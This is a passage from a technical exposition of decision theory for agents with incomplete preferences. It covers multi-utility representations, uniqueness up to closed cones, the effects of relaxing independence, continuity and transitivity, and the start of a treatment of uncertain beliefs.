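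The amounts s and t also show how to derive a preference. Section 1 compared a lottery p, which gives middle with probability 0.6, with a lottery q, which gives middle with probability 0.5 and best with probability 0.02. Both give worst otherwise. The switch from q to p is (0.1, −0.02), so s = 0.125 and t = 0.025. Exchanging a 0.025 chance of middle in q for the same chance of playing the 70% lottery gives a lottery that is no worse, by the second judgement and independence. This new lottery gives middle with probability 0.475, best with probability 0.0375 and worst with probability 0.4875. Since 0.0375 is 30% of 0.125, it contains a 0.125 chance of playing the 30% lottery. Exchanging that for a 0.125 chance of middle is no worse, by the first judgement. It raises the chance of middle to 0.6 and lowers the chance of best to zero, which gives p.

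This agent can therefore be described equivalently by the two judgements from which all its other preferences follow, or by the two utility functions, x = 0.3 and x = 0.7, that test whether a preference follows. Each judgement also constrains the utility functions. If worst has utility 0, middle g and best h, the 30% judgement requires g ≥ 0.3h and the 70% judgement requires 0.7h ≥ g. Together they imply that h is positive unless g and h are both zero. Every non-constant function that satisfies both constraints can therefore be rescaled to give best a utility of 1, and middle then has utility x = g/h, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

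If an agent who accepts these two judgements also considers middle at least as good as the 45% lottery, its cone grows, and the range of x shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.7. The agent can now rank middle against the 40% lottery but still not against the 50% lottery. In general, adding a preference can only remove functions from the dual cone.

### When no finite list is enough

With three outcomes, switches lie in a plane, so at most three judgements generate any closed preference cone. With four outcomes, the cone can be round, and no finite list of judgements generates a round cone.

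Suppose a fourth outcome, *alternative*, also lies between worst and best, and let y be its utility. The agent's set contains every pair (x, y) inside a circle of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.5). The lowest value of x in the circle is 0.3, as is the lowest value of y, so middle and alternative are each at least as good as the 30% lottery. These two judgements imply that a coin toss between middle and alternative is also at least as good as the 30% lottery. But no pair in the circle has both values equal to 0.3, and the coin toss's lowest score is about 0.359. The agent therefore also prefers the coin toss to the 35% lottery, which doesn't follow from the two earlier judgements. Every other mixture, such as 60% middle and 40% alternative, has a slightly different lowest score. Each mixture gives a judgement that no finite list of the others implies.

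Danan and colleagues note that Dubra and Ok, in a 2002 article, found an extra finiteness axiom that holds exactly when the cone has finitely many flat sides. Round cones make it harder to combine the preferences of several people. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society all have complete preferences over lotteries, and society adopts every preference that the individuals share, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Danan and colleagues extend this result to incomplete preferences, but need an extra closedness condition. They give an example with two people, one with complete preferences and one with a disc of utility functions over four outcomes. Society adopts every preference the two share, but no weighted sum of one function from each person equals society's utility function. Such sums only approach it, with weights that grow without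 limit. If both cones had finitely many flat sides, society's function would equal such a sum.

### What infinitely many outcomes add to the proof

When there are infinitely many outcomes, the cone is still convex and still fully determines the preferences. Showing that it is closed is harder, because the proof above used an interior point, and a convex cone in infinitely many dimensions may not have one.

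Where they needed it, Shapley and Baucells assumed that a preorder's cone has an interior point, and they called such preorders "proper". Dubra and colleagues objected that it was "not at all easy to see what sort of a primitive axiom" on preferences would support this assumption. McCarthy and colleagues later answered that a preorder is proper exactly when some single preference is large enough to outweigh any other. In the running example, the preference for best over worst is large enough, because a sufficiently large chance of getting best instead of worst makes up for giving up any other improvement. An agent may have no such preference if it judges options by infinitely many separate criteria and each improvement affects only finitely many of them.

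Dubra and colleagues instead used their stronger continuity axiom to prove that the cone is closed. Leonetti considers this the technical difficulty in such theorems, and notes that the rest follows from standard facts about closed cones.

The difficulty is that a switch in the cone is a multiple of a difference between lotteries, and the multiples can grow along a sequence. For example, the nth switch could be n times the switch from $50 for certain to $50 + 1/n for certain. As n increases, both lotteries converge to $50 for certain. Even if the multiplied switches converged, the continuity axiom would imply only that $50 is at least as good as $50, not that the limit belonged to the cone.

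The multiplied switches do not converge. Under the continuous utility function that assigns each sum z the square root of its distance from $50, the multiplied switch scores n·√(1/n) = √n, which grows without limit. More generally, the uniform boundedness principle, a standard theorem of functional analysis, implies that in any convergent sequence of switches there is a fixed bound on how much probability each switch moves in total.

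Each switch in the sequence can be written as αₙ(pₙ − qₙ), where pₙ and qₙ have no outcomes in common. Leonetti uses this decomposition for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, and it works here too. By independence, removing what the original lotteries shared preserves the preference, so pₙ ≽ qₙ. The number αₙ is the total chance that the switch moves, which is bounded. Since the lotteries on a compact metric space form a compact space, αₙ, pₙ and qₙ all converge along some subsequence, to α, p and q. By the continuity axiom p ≽ q, so the limit α(p − q) belongs to the cone, which completes the step.

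In infinitely many dimensions, a set can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences and still not be closed. The Krein–Šmulian theorem rules this out for convex sets in the space that Dubra and colleagues use, so the separation argument works as before. The function it gives is continuous because convergence of lotteries is defined using continuous functions.

Whether independence and continuity guarantee an exact representation depends on the form of the continuity axiom. McCarthy and colleagues show that when there are uncountably many outcomes and continuity is only the closed-set condition, some preorders satisfy both axioms but no set of utility functions represents them exactly.

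## How much about the set do the preferences fix?

The existence proof allows more than one choice of set. One can collect a function for each ranking the agent lacks, or take every function that respects the rankings it has, and either set matches the preferences exactly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves less freedom, since only the scale and zero point of the utility function can change. In their abstract, Dubra and colleagues call the representing set "unique in a well defined sense", and that sense needs explaining.

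### The uniqueness theorem

Starting from a set U, one can build further utility functions in four ways: multiply a function by a number that is not negative, add a constant function (one that gives every outcome the same number), add functions together, or take the limit of a sequence of functions. Let ⟨U⟩ contain everything that these operations produce. In symbols,

⟨U⟩ = cl(cone(U) + constants),

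where cone(U) contains every sum of non-negative multiples of members of U, and cl adds the limits. Like the preference cone of an agent with continuous preferences, ⟨U⟩ is a closed convex cone, but its members are utility functions rather than switches between lotteries. The uniqueness theorem of Dubra and colleagues states that two non-empty sets U and V represent the same preferences if and only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩.

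One direction holds because none of the operations can produce a function that reverses a ranking shared by every function in U. Suppose every function in U scores p at least as high as q. Multiplying a function by a positive number does not change the sign of the difference between the two scores. A negative multiplier would, which is why the theorem excludes it. Adding a constant function changes both scores by the same amount, because the probabilities in each lottery sum to one. If two functions each score p at least as high as q, so does their sum, and so does any mixture of them, which is a sum with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Limits also preserve the ranking, because a sequence of differences that are all zero or more cannot have a negative limit. So U and ⟨U⟩ represent the same preferences.

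Limits can add functions quite unlike the originals. Suppose U consists of the functions that give worst 0, middle n and best 1, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Dividing the nth function by n gives worst 0, middle 1 and best 1/n. In the limit, worst gets 0, middle 1 and best 0. Adding this limit function to U changes no preference, even though it ranks best and worst equally and every function in U ranks best above worst.

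For the other direction, suppose V contains a function v that lies outside ⟨U⟩. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a list of numbers, one for each outcome, whose score is positive under v and zero or less under every function in ⟨U⟩. Since ⟨U⟩ contains the positive and negative constant functions, the numbers must sum to zero, so the list is a positive multiple of a switch from some lottery q to some lottery p. Every function in U scores q at least as high as p, but v scores p higher, so U and V represent different preferences. For example, if U runs from x = 0.3 to x = 0.7 and v has x = 0.2, then q can be middle and p the 25% lottery.

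This argument doesn't need the outcomes to form a compact space. Dubra and colleagues prove uniqueness for bounded continuous functions on any metric space, a wider domain than their existence theorem covers. Leonetti proves it for countably many outcomes, with no restriction on the functions, and McCarthy and colleagues prove it for any options that one can mix.

When U contains a single non-constant function u, ⟨U⟩ contains only the functions a·u + b with a ≥ 0, because sums and limits of such functions have the same form. This gives the ordinary uniqueness result that any other single function representing the same preferences must be a·u + b with a > 0. The case a = 0 is ruled out because a constant function would make the agent indifferent between all lotteries.

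### Two functions or infinitely many

Section 2 showed that the functions with x = 0.3 and x = 0.7 are enough to determine the running agent's preferences. Every function between them is a mixture of the two, with weight (0.7 − x)/0.4 on the function with x = 0.3 and the rest on the other. For x = 0.4, the weights are three quarters and one quarter. In the theorem's terms, the pair therefore generates the same cone as the whole interval, and so does the pair with x = 0.5 added.

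Suppose each utility function belongs to one member of a committee that ranks options only when all its members agree. A committee of two, whose members put x at 0.3 and 0.7, has the same preferences as a committee of a hundred that adds 98 members with values in between, so you can't infer a committee's size from its preferences.

The preferences do fix the smallest number of functions needed to represent them. Here that number is two, because a single function would rank every pair. For the agent in section 3 whose pairs (x, y) fill a disc, no finite number is enough. But the circle around the disc represents the same preferences as the full disc, since every point inside is a mixture of two points on the circle. Not all of the circle is needed either. Dubra and colleagues show that when the outcomes form a compact metric space, a countable list of functions is always enough, because such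 a list can come arbitrarily close to every function in the set.

So an agent torn between exactly two valuations of middle, 0.3 and 0.7, ranks every pair of lotteries as an agent does who finds every valuation in between acceptable too. (Section 7 shows that the two sets can still lead to different choices from larger menus, and section 6 that the question of what lies in between matters more once beliefs are unsettled as well.)

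The end points can be dropped too. The interval without 0.3 and 0.7 has the same limits as the interval with them, so it represents the same preferences, and all its members are Aumann utilities. McCarthy and colleagues show that a set of Aumann utilities can represent the preferences whenever they have a representing set and at least one Aumann utility w. Adding a small multiple of w to each function u in the representing set gives such a set. Each sum scores a strictly preferred option higher, because u never scores it lower and w always scores it higher. As the multiple shrinks, the sum tends to u, so the new functions generate the same cone as the old ones. For example, adding a tenth of the function with x = 0.5 to the one with x = 0.3 gives worst 0, middle 0.35 and best 1.1, which rescales to x ≈ 0.318.

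### Averaging the functions

One could summarise the set by averaging its functions. Averaging those with x = 0.3 and x = 0.7 as written gives worst 0, middle 0.5 and best 1, and on that average the 60% lottery has a higher expected utility than middle.

Now multiply the function with x = 0.7 by 10, so that worst has 0, middle 7 and best 10. This represents the same preferences as before, alone or in the set. But the average becomes worst 0, middle 3.65 and best 5.5, which puts middle at about 0.66 of the way from worst to best. On this average the 60% lottery loses to middle. More generally, if the multiplier is c, the average puts middle at

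(0.3 + 0.7c)/(1 + c).

The 60% lottery and middle tie when c is 3. Different values of c can put middle anywhere strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, so an average can settle any comparison this agent leaves open, in either direction. Only the scale matters here, since adding 5 to every value of one function would leave the ranking unchanged.

Fixing the scale by always giving worst 0 and best 1, as the running example does, makes the average definite, but the preferences give no reason to choose this convention over others. One could just as well fix the values of worst and middle, or of middle and best. Each row of the table averages the same two functions with equal weights.

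| Values held fixed | Function with x = 0.3 (worst, middle, best) | Function with x = 0.7 (worst, middle, best) | Position of middle on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst 0, best 1 | 0, 0.3, 1 | 0, 0.7, 1 | 0.50 |
| worst 0, middle 1 | 0, 1, 3.33 | 0, 1, 1.43 | 0.42 |
| middle 0, best 1 | −0.43, 0, 1 | −2.33, 0, 1 | 0.58 |

An agent who fixed the utilities of worst and middle would conclude that the 45% lottery beats middle, while one who fixed the utilities of worst and best would conclude that middle beats the lottery. Using the centre of the interval is no better justified than using the average, because x = 0.5 is the midpoint only on the scale in the top row.

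Even with the scale fixed, the average depends on which redundant functions the set includes. With worst at 0 and best at 1, adding the function with x = 0.4 to the pair changes no preference but lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.467. The 48% lottery then beats middle instead of losing to it.

Adding up a list of functions with shrinking weights, as in section 2, produces Aumann utilities that are arbitrary in the same way. Dubra and colleagues scale each function by its size and halve the weight at each step. If the list is x = 0.3 followed by x = 0.7, the result puts middle at about 0.43. Reversing the list puts it at about 0.57. Both results are Aumann utilities, but they rank middle and the 50% lottery in opposite orders.

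The weights have a meaning only if we add information that rankings of lotteries do not contain, such as a probability that each valuation is correct, or a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The same is true of the weights in Harsanyi's sums of individual utilities. Danan and colleagues point out that the problem is worse when individuals have incomplete preferences, because society also has to select a utility function for each person. Suppose the utility of x ranges from 0.3 to 0.4 for Ann and from 0.6 to 0.7 for Bob, and is 0.5 for society, with worst at 0 and best at 1 for all three. Society could be giving Ann and Bob equal weight and using 0.4 for her and 0.6 for him, giving Ann two thirds of the weight and using 0.4 and 0.7, or giving her one third and using 0.3 and 0.6. If Ann and Bob had complete preferences, with x at 0.3 for her and 0.7 for him on the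 same scale, the weights would have to be equal.

### What the preferences do fix

Although the preferences leave the number, scale and weighting of the functions open, they fix ⟨U⟩. It is the largest representing set, and it contains exactly the functions that never reverse the agent's weak preferences. (With infinitely many outcomes, it is the largest within the class of functions that the theorem admits, such as the bounded continuous ones.) Conversely, ⟨U⟩ determines whether and how the agent ranks any two lotteries. Preferences that satisfy the axioms therefore correspond one to one with largest representing sets.

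If every non-constant function puts best above worst, two sets over finitely many outcomes can be compared more conveniently by dropping the constant functions, rescaling the rest so that worst gets 0 and best gets 1, and adding all mixtures and limits. The two sets represent the same preferences exactly when the results are the same. For the running agent, the result is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, whichever set representing its preferences one starts with. Its preferences therefore fix the range of its valuations of middle, but an average valuation of 0.5 depends on which set is chosen to represent them.

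With several intermediate outcomes, the utility range of each one doesn't determine all of an agent's preferences. An agent whose pairs (x, y) fill the whole square from 0.3 to 0.7 has the same two ranges as the agent with the disc. But the agent with the disc prefers the coin toss between middle and alternative to the 35% lottery, while the agent with the square can't rank the two.

### When one agent's preferences extend another's

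One agent's preferences extend another's when they include all of the other's weak preferences. The preferences represented by V extend those represented by U exactly when ⟨V⟩ lies inside ⟨U⟩. In that case, every function in V respects each preference on which all the functions in U agree. If some function in V lay outside ⟨U⟩, the separation argument above would give a preference of U's agent that this function reverses. Danan and colleagues use this result in their version of Harsanyi's theorem. Since society's preferences extend those that the individuals share, society's utility functions must lie inside the closed cone that the individuals' functions generate together.

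To tell whether one agent's preferences extend another's, one has to compare ⟨U⟩ and ⟨V⟩, not U and V. The pairs {0.3, 0.7} and {0.4, 0.6} have no member in common, but the preferences of the agent with the narrower pair extend those of the agent with the wider one. For example, the agent with the narrower pair ranks middle above the 35% lottery, while the other leaves them unranked. With {0.3, 0.6} and {0.4, 0.7}, neither agent's preferences extend the other's, because only the first agent ranks the 65% lottery above middle and only the second ranks middle above the 35% lottery.

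Each complete extension of the running agent's preferences corresponds to one x from 0.3 to 0.7, except total indifference, which counts trivially because it includes every weak preference. The extensions that keep every strict preference are those represented by an Aumann utility. The agent's preferences are exactly the rankings on which all these extensions agree.

An agent can have fewer gaps than another without extending the other's preferences. An agent with complete preferences and x = 0.9 has no gaps, but it ranks middle above the 80% lottery, which contradicts the running agent. Karni and Vierø call one agent's preferences more incomplete than another's when the first agent is undecided about every option that the second is undecided about. They count indifference as being undecided, so the agent with x = 0.9 is undecided between middle and a chance of best only when that chance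 is 0.9, which lies outside the running agent's range. Neither range contains the other, so this definition doesn't rank the two agents, though the one with x = 0.9 seems plainly more decisive. Karni and Vierø therefore also compare the widths of the gaps, which here are zero and 0.4. Widths rank any two agents at a given lottery, but they don't show whether the agents agree on anything. For example, the sets {0.3, 0.6} and {0.4, 0.7} both have a width of 0.3.

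## Which assumptions can be dropped, and which cannot?

The one-to-one match in section 4 between preferences and largest representing sets holds for preorders that satisfy independence and continuity. The existence theorem of Dubra and colleagues also requires the outcomes to form a compact metric space. When one of these conditions fails, functions can often still describe the agent's preferences, but they may be of a different kind, or the rule for deriving preferences from them may have to change.

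### Independence

Every preorder can be represented by a set of functions, whether or not it satisfies independence. For each lottery r, let f_r(p) be 1 if p ≽ r and 0 otherwise. If p ≽ q, then by transitivity p ≽ r whenever q ≽ r, so f_r(p) ≥ f_r(q) for every r. If p ≽ q fails, then f_q(q) = 1, because q ≽ q, but f_q(p) = 0. So p ≽ q exactly when f_r(p) ≥ f_r(q) for every r.

This argument doesn't use probabilities, so it would work equally well for cars. Each f_r assigns a value to a lottery, and that value need not be the average of the values of its outcomes. For example, suppose an agent follows the rule from section 1, which sets middle at 0.5 and leaves lotteries unranked when their scores differ by less than 0.2, except that the agent treats lotteries with the same score as equally good. These preferences form a preorder but violate independence. The function for the 50% lottery assigns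 1 to every lottery that scores exactly 0.5 or at least 0.7, and 0 to the rest. It therefore assigns 1 to the 70% lottery and 0 to the 30% lottery. A coin toss between those two is the 50% lottery, which has value 1 rather than the average, 0.5.

Such a representation only restates the agent's rankings in another notation. In section 3, every other comparison the agent could make followed from two judgements by independence, whereas the functions f_r imply only the comparisons already on the list. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal 2025) goes a little further without lotteries by treating each ranking of one alternative over another as a favourable trade and letting trades add up, which produces a cone like the one in section 3. For finitely many alternatives, the functions that respect this cone recover the rankings exactly, but they include every function that respects the order. If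 the agent has only ranked best above middle and middle above worst, any three numbers in that order will do, and x can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

Independence is essential if the functions are to be expected utilities, but half of it can be derived from the other half. Shapley and Baucells proved that if the closed-set condition holds and adding a common part to two lotteries never reverses a weak preference, then removing a common part never reverses one either. This can fail without the closed-set condition. McCarthy and colleagues describe what amounts to an agent who prefers best for certain to anything less, but is indifferent between all lotteries in which best is less than certain. Adding a common part never reverses this agent's weak preferences, but removing one can. The agent is indifferent between worst and a lottery with equal chances of best and worst, yet prefers best to worst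 once the shared half chance of worst is removed. Section 8 discusses whether a rational agent should satisfy independence.

### The number of outcomes

Dubra and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds for any set of outcomes when each lottery has only finitely many possible results. Leonetti proved that it holds if and only if the set of outcomes is countable. The continuity axiom in this result concerns sequences of lotteries whose expected utilities converge under every utility function, including unbounded ones. For countably many outcomes, the closed-set condition is already enough (section 2).

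When there are uncountably many outcomes, Leonetti constructs preferences that satisfy independence and the sequence axiom but that no set of utility functions represents. (McCarthy and colleagues use a very similar cone, based on Victor Klee's work from 1953.) Arrange the outcomes in pairs, and call getting the first member of a pair instead of the second a swap. Call one of these swaps a. The agent does not regard a alone as an improvement, but for any n other swaps, it accepts a together with 1/n² of each of them. These additions total 1/n of a swap, so they can be made as small as one likes by spreading them over more pairs.

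Suppose a utility function respected all these judgements and scored a at −1. Every sweetener would then have to score at least 1, and with n = 1 this means that every other swap scores at least 1. Each swap has a finite score and there are uncountably many swaps, so for some whole number k infinitely many of them must score at most k. If we choose n of those, the sweetener scores at most

n · k/n² = k/n,

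which is below 1 once n exceeds k. So no such function exists. Every function that respects the agent's judgements scores a at zero or more, and unanimity therefore counts a as an improvement, which the agent does not.

The argument fails with countably many outcomes because the scores can keep rising. If we list the other swaps in order and give the jth one a score of 2j − 1, any n of them add up to at least 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n². Every sweetener therefore scores at least 1, and a can have a score of −1.

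Continuity doesn't force the agent to accept a, even though the sweeteners become very small. A sequence of accepted switches that approaches a must use more and more pairs, because sweeteners drawn from a fixed finite stock of pairs cannot shrink below a certain size. But some utility function rises so steeply along the new pairs that the expected utilities diverge. The sequence therefore does not converge in the sense that the axiom uses, so the axiom does not apply to its apparent limit.

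The example works only if there is no limit to how much a swap can be worth to the agent. Suppose instead that the agent considers one outcome at least as good as all the others, and another at least as bad as all the others. No swap can be worth more than the switch from worst to best, so the agent accepts a together with 1/n of that switch, for every n. The closed-set condition then requires it to accept a alone.

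McCarthy and colleagues generalise this using a condition they call countable domination. It requires a countable list of preferences such that, for each of the agent's preferences, some multiple of a preference on the list outweighs it. When countable domination holds, the closed-set condition guarantees an exact representation, however many outcomes there are. An agent with a best and a worst outcome satisfies countable domination with a list containing only the preference for the best outcome over the worst. The agent in Section 3, who judges options by infinitely many separate criteria, also satisfies it if the criteria are countable. Countable domination is sufficient but not necessary.

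The other option is to strengthen the continuity axiom. Leonetti and McCarthy et al. both leave open whether extending it from ordinary sequences to nets, which generalise sequences, would be enough. Leonetti does prove that a still stronger axiom, based on a notion of closeness that Kannai used in extending Aumann's work, restores the theorem for any set of outcomes. But every function in the set must then give the same utility to all but countably many outcomes. If the outcomes are the sums from $0 to $100 and the agent considers more money at least as good as less, each function must be constant strictly between $0 and $100, because there are uncountably many sums on either side of any sum in between. An agent who satisfies the axiom must therefore be indifferent between $1 and $99, which seems too restrictive for a theorem about money.

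### Continuity

Section 2 showed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's Archimedean axiom excludes agents with ordinary gaps in their preferences. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives a more extreme example with the three outcomes used here. The utility of middle is x, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, and the agent prefers p to q when p has higher expected utility under every such x. It therefore prefers best to middle and middle to worst. The Archimedean axiom requires some lottery with positive chances of both best and worst to be better than middle, and another to be worse. Neither exists, because x can be above or below any chance of best that a lottery offers. These are the preferences of someone who has only ranked the three outcomes. They satisfy the closed-set condition, and the set of all x from 0 to 1 represents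 them.

Seidenfeld and colleagues use a different axiom. Suppose each lottery in one sequence is strictly better than its counterpart in another, and the sequences converge to p and q respectively. Their axiom requires anything strictly better than p to be strictly better than q, and anything strictly worse than q to be strictly worse than p. It does not require p itself to be better than q. When preferences are complete, this axiom and independence together imply the Archimedean axiom, so the difference between the two appears only when preferences are incomplete.

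The example illustrates a general result that David Schmeidler proved in 1971. A preorder on a connected set, meaning one that does not split into two separate closed parts, must be complete if it contains at least one strict preference, its weak preferences still hold in the limit, and its strict preferences still hold after any small enough change in the alternatives. Schmeidler's theorem does not assume independence. Evren reports that Juan Dubra proved a variant for lotteries in 2011 that combines independence with conditions on mixtures.

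The cone from section 3 shows why such a result holds. Assume the closed-set condition, and that if p ≻ q, then mixing small enough amounts of any other lotteries into p and q leaves p strictly better. Let v be a strict improvement and suppose, for contradiction, that the agent leaves a switch w unranked, so that neither w nor −w belongs to the cone K. Consider the switches (1 − t)v + tw as t goes from 0 to 1. Since K is closed and convex and contains v but not w, these switches belong to K from t = 0 up to some last value t* < 1. This t* is greater than 0 because v remains a strict improvement after small changes.

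Let z be the switch at t*. If the agent were indifferent about z, then −z would also belong to K. Adding −z to (1 − t*)v gives −t*w, so −w would belong to K, contrary to assumption. So z is a strict improvement, and it remains one after sufficiently small changes. The switches slightly beyond t* therefore also belong to K, which contradicts the choice of t*. So an agent who satisfies both conditions and has at least one strict preference has no gaps in its preferences.

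For the agent whose x runs from 0.3 to 0.7, let v be the switch from worst to best and w the switch from the 50% lottery to middle. On the way from v to w, the last acceptable switch comes at t* = 5/6 and equals 5/6 of the switch from the 30% lottery to middle. The agent strictly prefers middle to the 30% lottery, but as shown in section 2, it loses that preference if any chance of worst, however small, is mixed into middle. It satisfies the closed-set condition only because such small changes can undo its strict preferences at the boundary.

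If we drop continuity altogether, we can still represent complete preferences by giving each lottery a list of expected utilities instead of one, a result that goes back to Melvin Hausner and James Wendel in 1952. The agent compares two lotteries by the first number and turns to the next only when there is a tie. Such preferences are lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. For example, the agent in section 2 who cares first about avoiding worst compares minus the chance of worst, and then the chance of best. With n outcomes, the list never needs more than n − 1 numbers.

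As section 3 showed, no set of ordinary utility functions matches this agent's preferences. The general reason, given by Aryal, is that the functions consistent with a cone of preferences are all consistent with everything in the cone's closure, including limits that the agent rejects.

For incomplete preferences over finitely many outcomes, a set of lexicographic rankings can replace the set of utility functions. Suppose p ≽ q fails. Adding q ≽ p to the agent's preferences, along with everything that then follows, cannot introduce p ≽ q. If it did, p − q would equal k − t(p − q) for some t ≥ 0 and some k in K, the cone of the agent's original preferences. Then (1 + t)(p − q) would equal k, so p − q would already have been in K. One can settle the remaining gaps one at a time without implying p ≽ q, because if both ways of settling a gap implied it, one could combine the two derivations so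 that the added judgements cancelled, and p ≽ q would have followed without them. The result is a complete, lexicographic ranking that contains all the agent's preferences and rejects p ≽ q. Doing this for every missing preference gives a set of rankings whose unanimous judgements are exactly the agent's preferences.

For example, suppose that section 3's agent, who prefers middle to every lottery below 30% but cannot rank it against the 30% lottery, also prefers every lottery above 70% to middle but cannot rank the 70% lottery against it. No set of utility functions matches these preferences, but a pair of lexicographic rankings does. One uses x = 0.3 and breaks ties in favour of the lottery with less chance of middle. The other uses x = 0.7 and breaks ties in favour of the lottery with more chance of middle. Both rank middle above the 29% lottery. With x = 0.3, middle and the 30% lottery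 tie, and the tie-break favours the lottery. With x = 0.7, middle ranks higher. The two rankings disagree, so the agent cannot rank middle against the 30% lottery.

Seidenfeld and colleagues note that, without any continuity axiom, one can extend a strict partial order to a lexicographic one however many outcomes there are, provided that each lottery involves finitely many of them. McCarthy and colleagues mention another option, which needs only independence. A single function can represent the preferences if its values are vectors and one compares the vectors by a suitable partial order. (Section 10 discusses a proposal to give AI systems lexicographic preferences about being shut down.)

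### Strict preference as the starting point

By Schmeidler's theorem, if an agent's preferences are incomplete, its weak preferences can be preserved in limits or its strict preferences can be preserved under small changes, but not both. Dubra and colleagues assume the first, and the resulting set may contain functions that turn a strict preference into a tie, such as x = 0.3 in section 4. In 2017 Leandro Gorno showed that, in their setting, there is always a representing set made up entirely of Aumann utilities, such as section 4's interval from 0.3 to 0.7 without its end points.

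The end points have to be missing, because Evren proves that if a representing set is compact and every function in it respects every strict preference, then the preferences are either complete or contain no strict preference at all. This follows from Schmeidler's theorem, which requires strict preferences to survive small changes in the options. They do here, because when p scores higher than q under every function in a compact set, the smallest difference between the scores is still positive.

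Evren instead takes the course of making strict preferences robust, and changes the formula:

p ≻ q exactly when E_p[u] > E_q[u] for every u in U,

and the agent is indifferent between p and q exactly when every function scores them equally. Here U is compact and contains only Aumann utilities. The axioms require independence for strict preference and for indifference separately, and they require strict preferences to survive small changes. One further axiom covers indifference: if lotteries strictly better than q come arbitrarily close to p, and so do lotteries strictly worse than q, then the agent must be indifferent between p and q.

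Evren's formula, applied to the whole interval from 0.3 to 0.7, ranks middle above the 29% lottery but not above the 30% lottery, because the function with x = 0.3 gives middle and the 30% lottery equal scores. All the other functions give middle a higher score, so the agent isn't indifferent between the two, and the pair is unranked. These are the same preferences that took two lexicographic rankings to describe earlier.

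Under this formula, the agent does not prefer middle to the 30% lottery, even though one function in the set ranks them equally and all the others rank middle higher. Evren concedes that this is a disadvantage from a normative point of view, but accepts it because the resulting set makes it easier to find what an agent may choose, which section 7 discusses.

Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni start from the same kind of strict preference but define weak preference separately, so that it is preserved under limits. On their account, middle is at least as good as the 30% lottery and the 30% lottery is not at least as good as middle, but the agent still does not strictly prefer middle. This avoids Schmeidler's theorem by giving up one of its assumptions, the usual definition of "strictly better" as "at least as good, and not the other way round".

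### Transitivity

Section 3 used independence, but not transitivity, to show that the preference cone determines the preferences. Transitivity only ensured that the cone is convex. An agent with intransitive preferences still has a cone, but the sum of two improvements may not be an improvement, so the separating hyperplane theorem no longer applies.

Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, replace the set U with a family of sets of utility functions. They show that a reflexive relation satisfies independence if and only if there is such a family for which p ≽ q exactly when every set contains at least one function u with E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u]. They interpret the functions as an agent's different selves and each set as a coalition, which can block p in favour of q if every member gives p a lower expected utility than q. The agent considers p at least as good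 as q when no coalition blocks p in this way. Leonetti proves a version for any set of outcomes.

To prove this, for each switch v outside the cone K, let U_v be the set of all functions that score v below zero. A switch w outside K fails the test because every function in U_w scores w below zero. Now suppose w is inside K. For every v outside K, w is not a positive multiple of v, since otherwise v would also be in K. Some function in U_v therefore scores w at zero or above, so w passes the test.

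Two functions, with x = 0.3 and x = 0.7, illustrate the difference between a family and a set. Every set in the family must agree, so if each function forms its own set, both functions must agree. This is the unanimity rule, with its gaps. If the two functions form a single set, only one of them needs to agree. Then middle is at least as good as the 50% lottery because of x = 0.7, and the 50% lottery is at least as good as middle because of x = 0.3, so the agent is indifferent. The agent is also indifferent between middle and the 55% lottery, but strictly prefers the 55% lottery to the 50% lottery. The gap has become an intransitive indifference. The small-improvement argument in section 1 used transitivity to rule out this kind of indifference between the two careers.

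Majority voting is another case. Take three utility functions and let the family consist of the three possible pairs. Every pair contains a function that scores p at least as high as q exactly when at least two of the three functions do, so ≽ is majority rule. If the functions rank three outcomes, from best to worst, as A, B, C, as B, C, A, and as C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are complete and satisfy independence and continuity, but they form a cycle.

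Hara and colleagues also work out how adding axioms changes the family. Their results below are for continuous preferences that satisfy independence, with a compact set of outcomes.

| Further assumption | Form the family can take |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | Each set contains one function |
| Completeness | Any two sets have a function in common |
| Completeness, and no cycles of strict preference | All the sets have a function in common |
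| Completeness, and transitive strict preference | There is only one set |
| Completeness and transitivity | There is only one set, with one function |

The top row is the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, and the bottom row is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The majority example belongs in the second row because any two pairs of voters share a member, but no voter belongs to all three pairs.

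If a utility function belongs to every set, one lottery is weakly preferred to another whenever the function gives it at least as high an expected value. So any lottery that maximises the function's expected value is at least as good as every alternative. An agent whose strict preferences contain no cycles therefore has a best option among finitely many outcomes, even though its indifferences may be intransitive. A game between such agents, each with finitely many moves, also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. An equilibrium can be found by giving each player the shared function from that player's family and solving the resulting ordinary game.

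In experiments, people sometimes choose one gamble over another and then name a lower selling price for the gamble they chose. Hara and colleagues show that this preference reversal is possible for an agent whose strict preferences contain no cycles, but impossible if strict preference is also transitive. So they regard the common practice of inferring preferences from selling prices as suspect even for agents with no such cycles.

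## What if beliefs are unsettled as well as values?

So far the chances in every lottery have been known, but in most decisions they are not. The patient in section 1 may be unsure both how much length of life to trade for quality and whether the disease is a type that responds to treatment. The patient may then be unable to rank two treatments because of unsettled values, unsettled beliefs or both. The 1995 theory of Seidenfeld and colleagues covers all three cases.

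### Acts, beliefs and values

In this theory, the agent has preferences over horse lotteries, which Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. A horse lottery, or act, yields a lottery in each state of the world. One act in the 1995 paper yields a 50–50 chance of $10 or $20 if the Republicans win the next presidential election, and otherwise a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $10. The agent knows the chances inside each lottery, as with a roulette wheel, but has to form its own view of who will win the election, as with a horse race. An ordinary lottery is an act that yields the same lottery in every state. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries in each state, so independence applies to acts as it does to lotteries.

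With two states, 1 and 2, and the usual three outcomes, an agent whose beliefs and values are settled has a single probability-utility pair (p, x), where p is the probability of state 1 and x is the utility of middle. The agent scores an act by averaging the expected utilities of the act's two lotteries, with weights p and 1 − p. A bet on state 1, which yields best in state 1 and worst in state 2, scores p. An act that yields middle in state 1 and worst in state 2 scores px.

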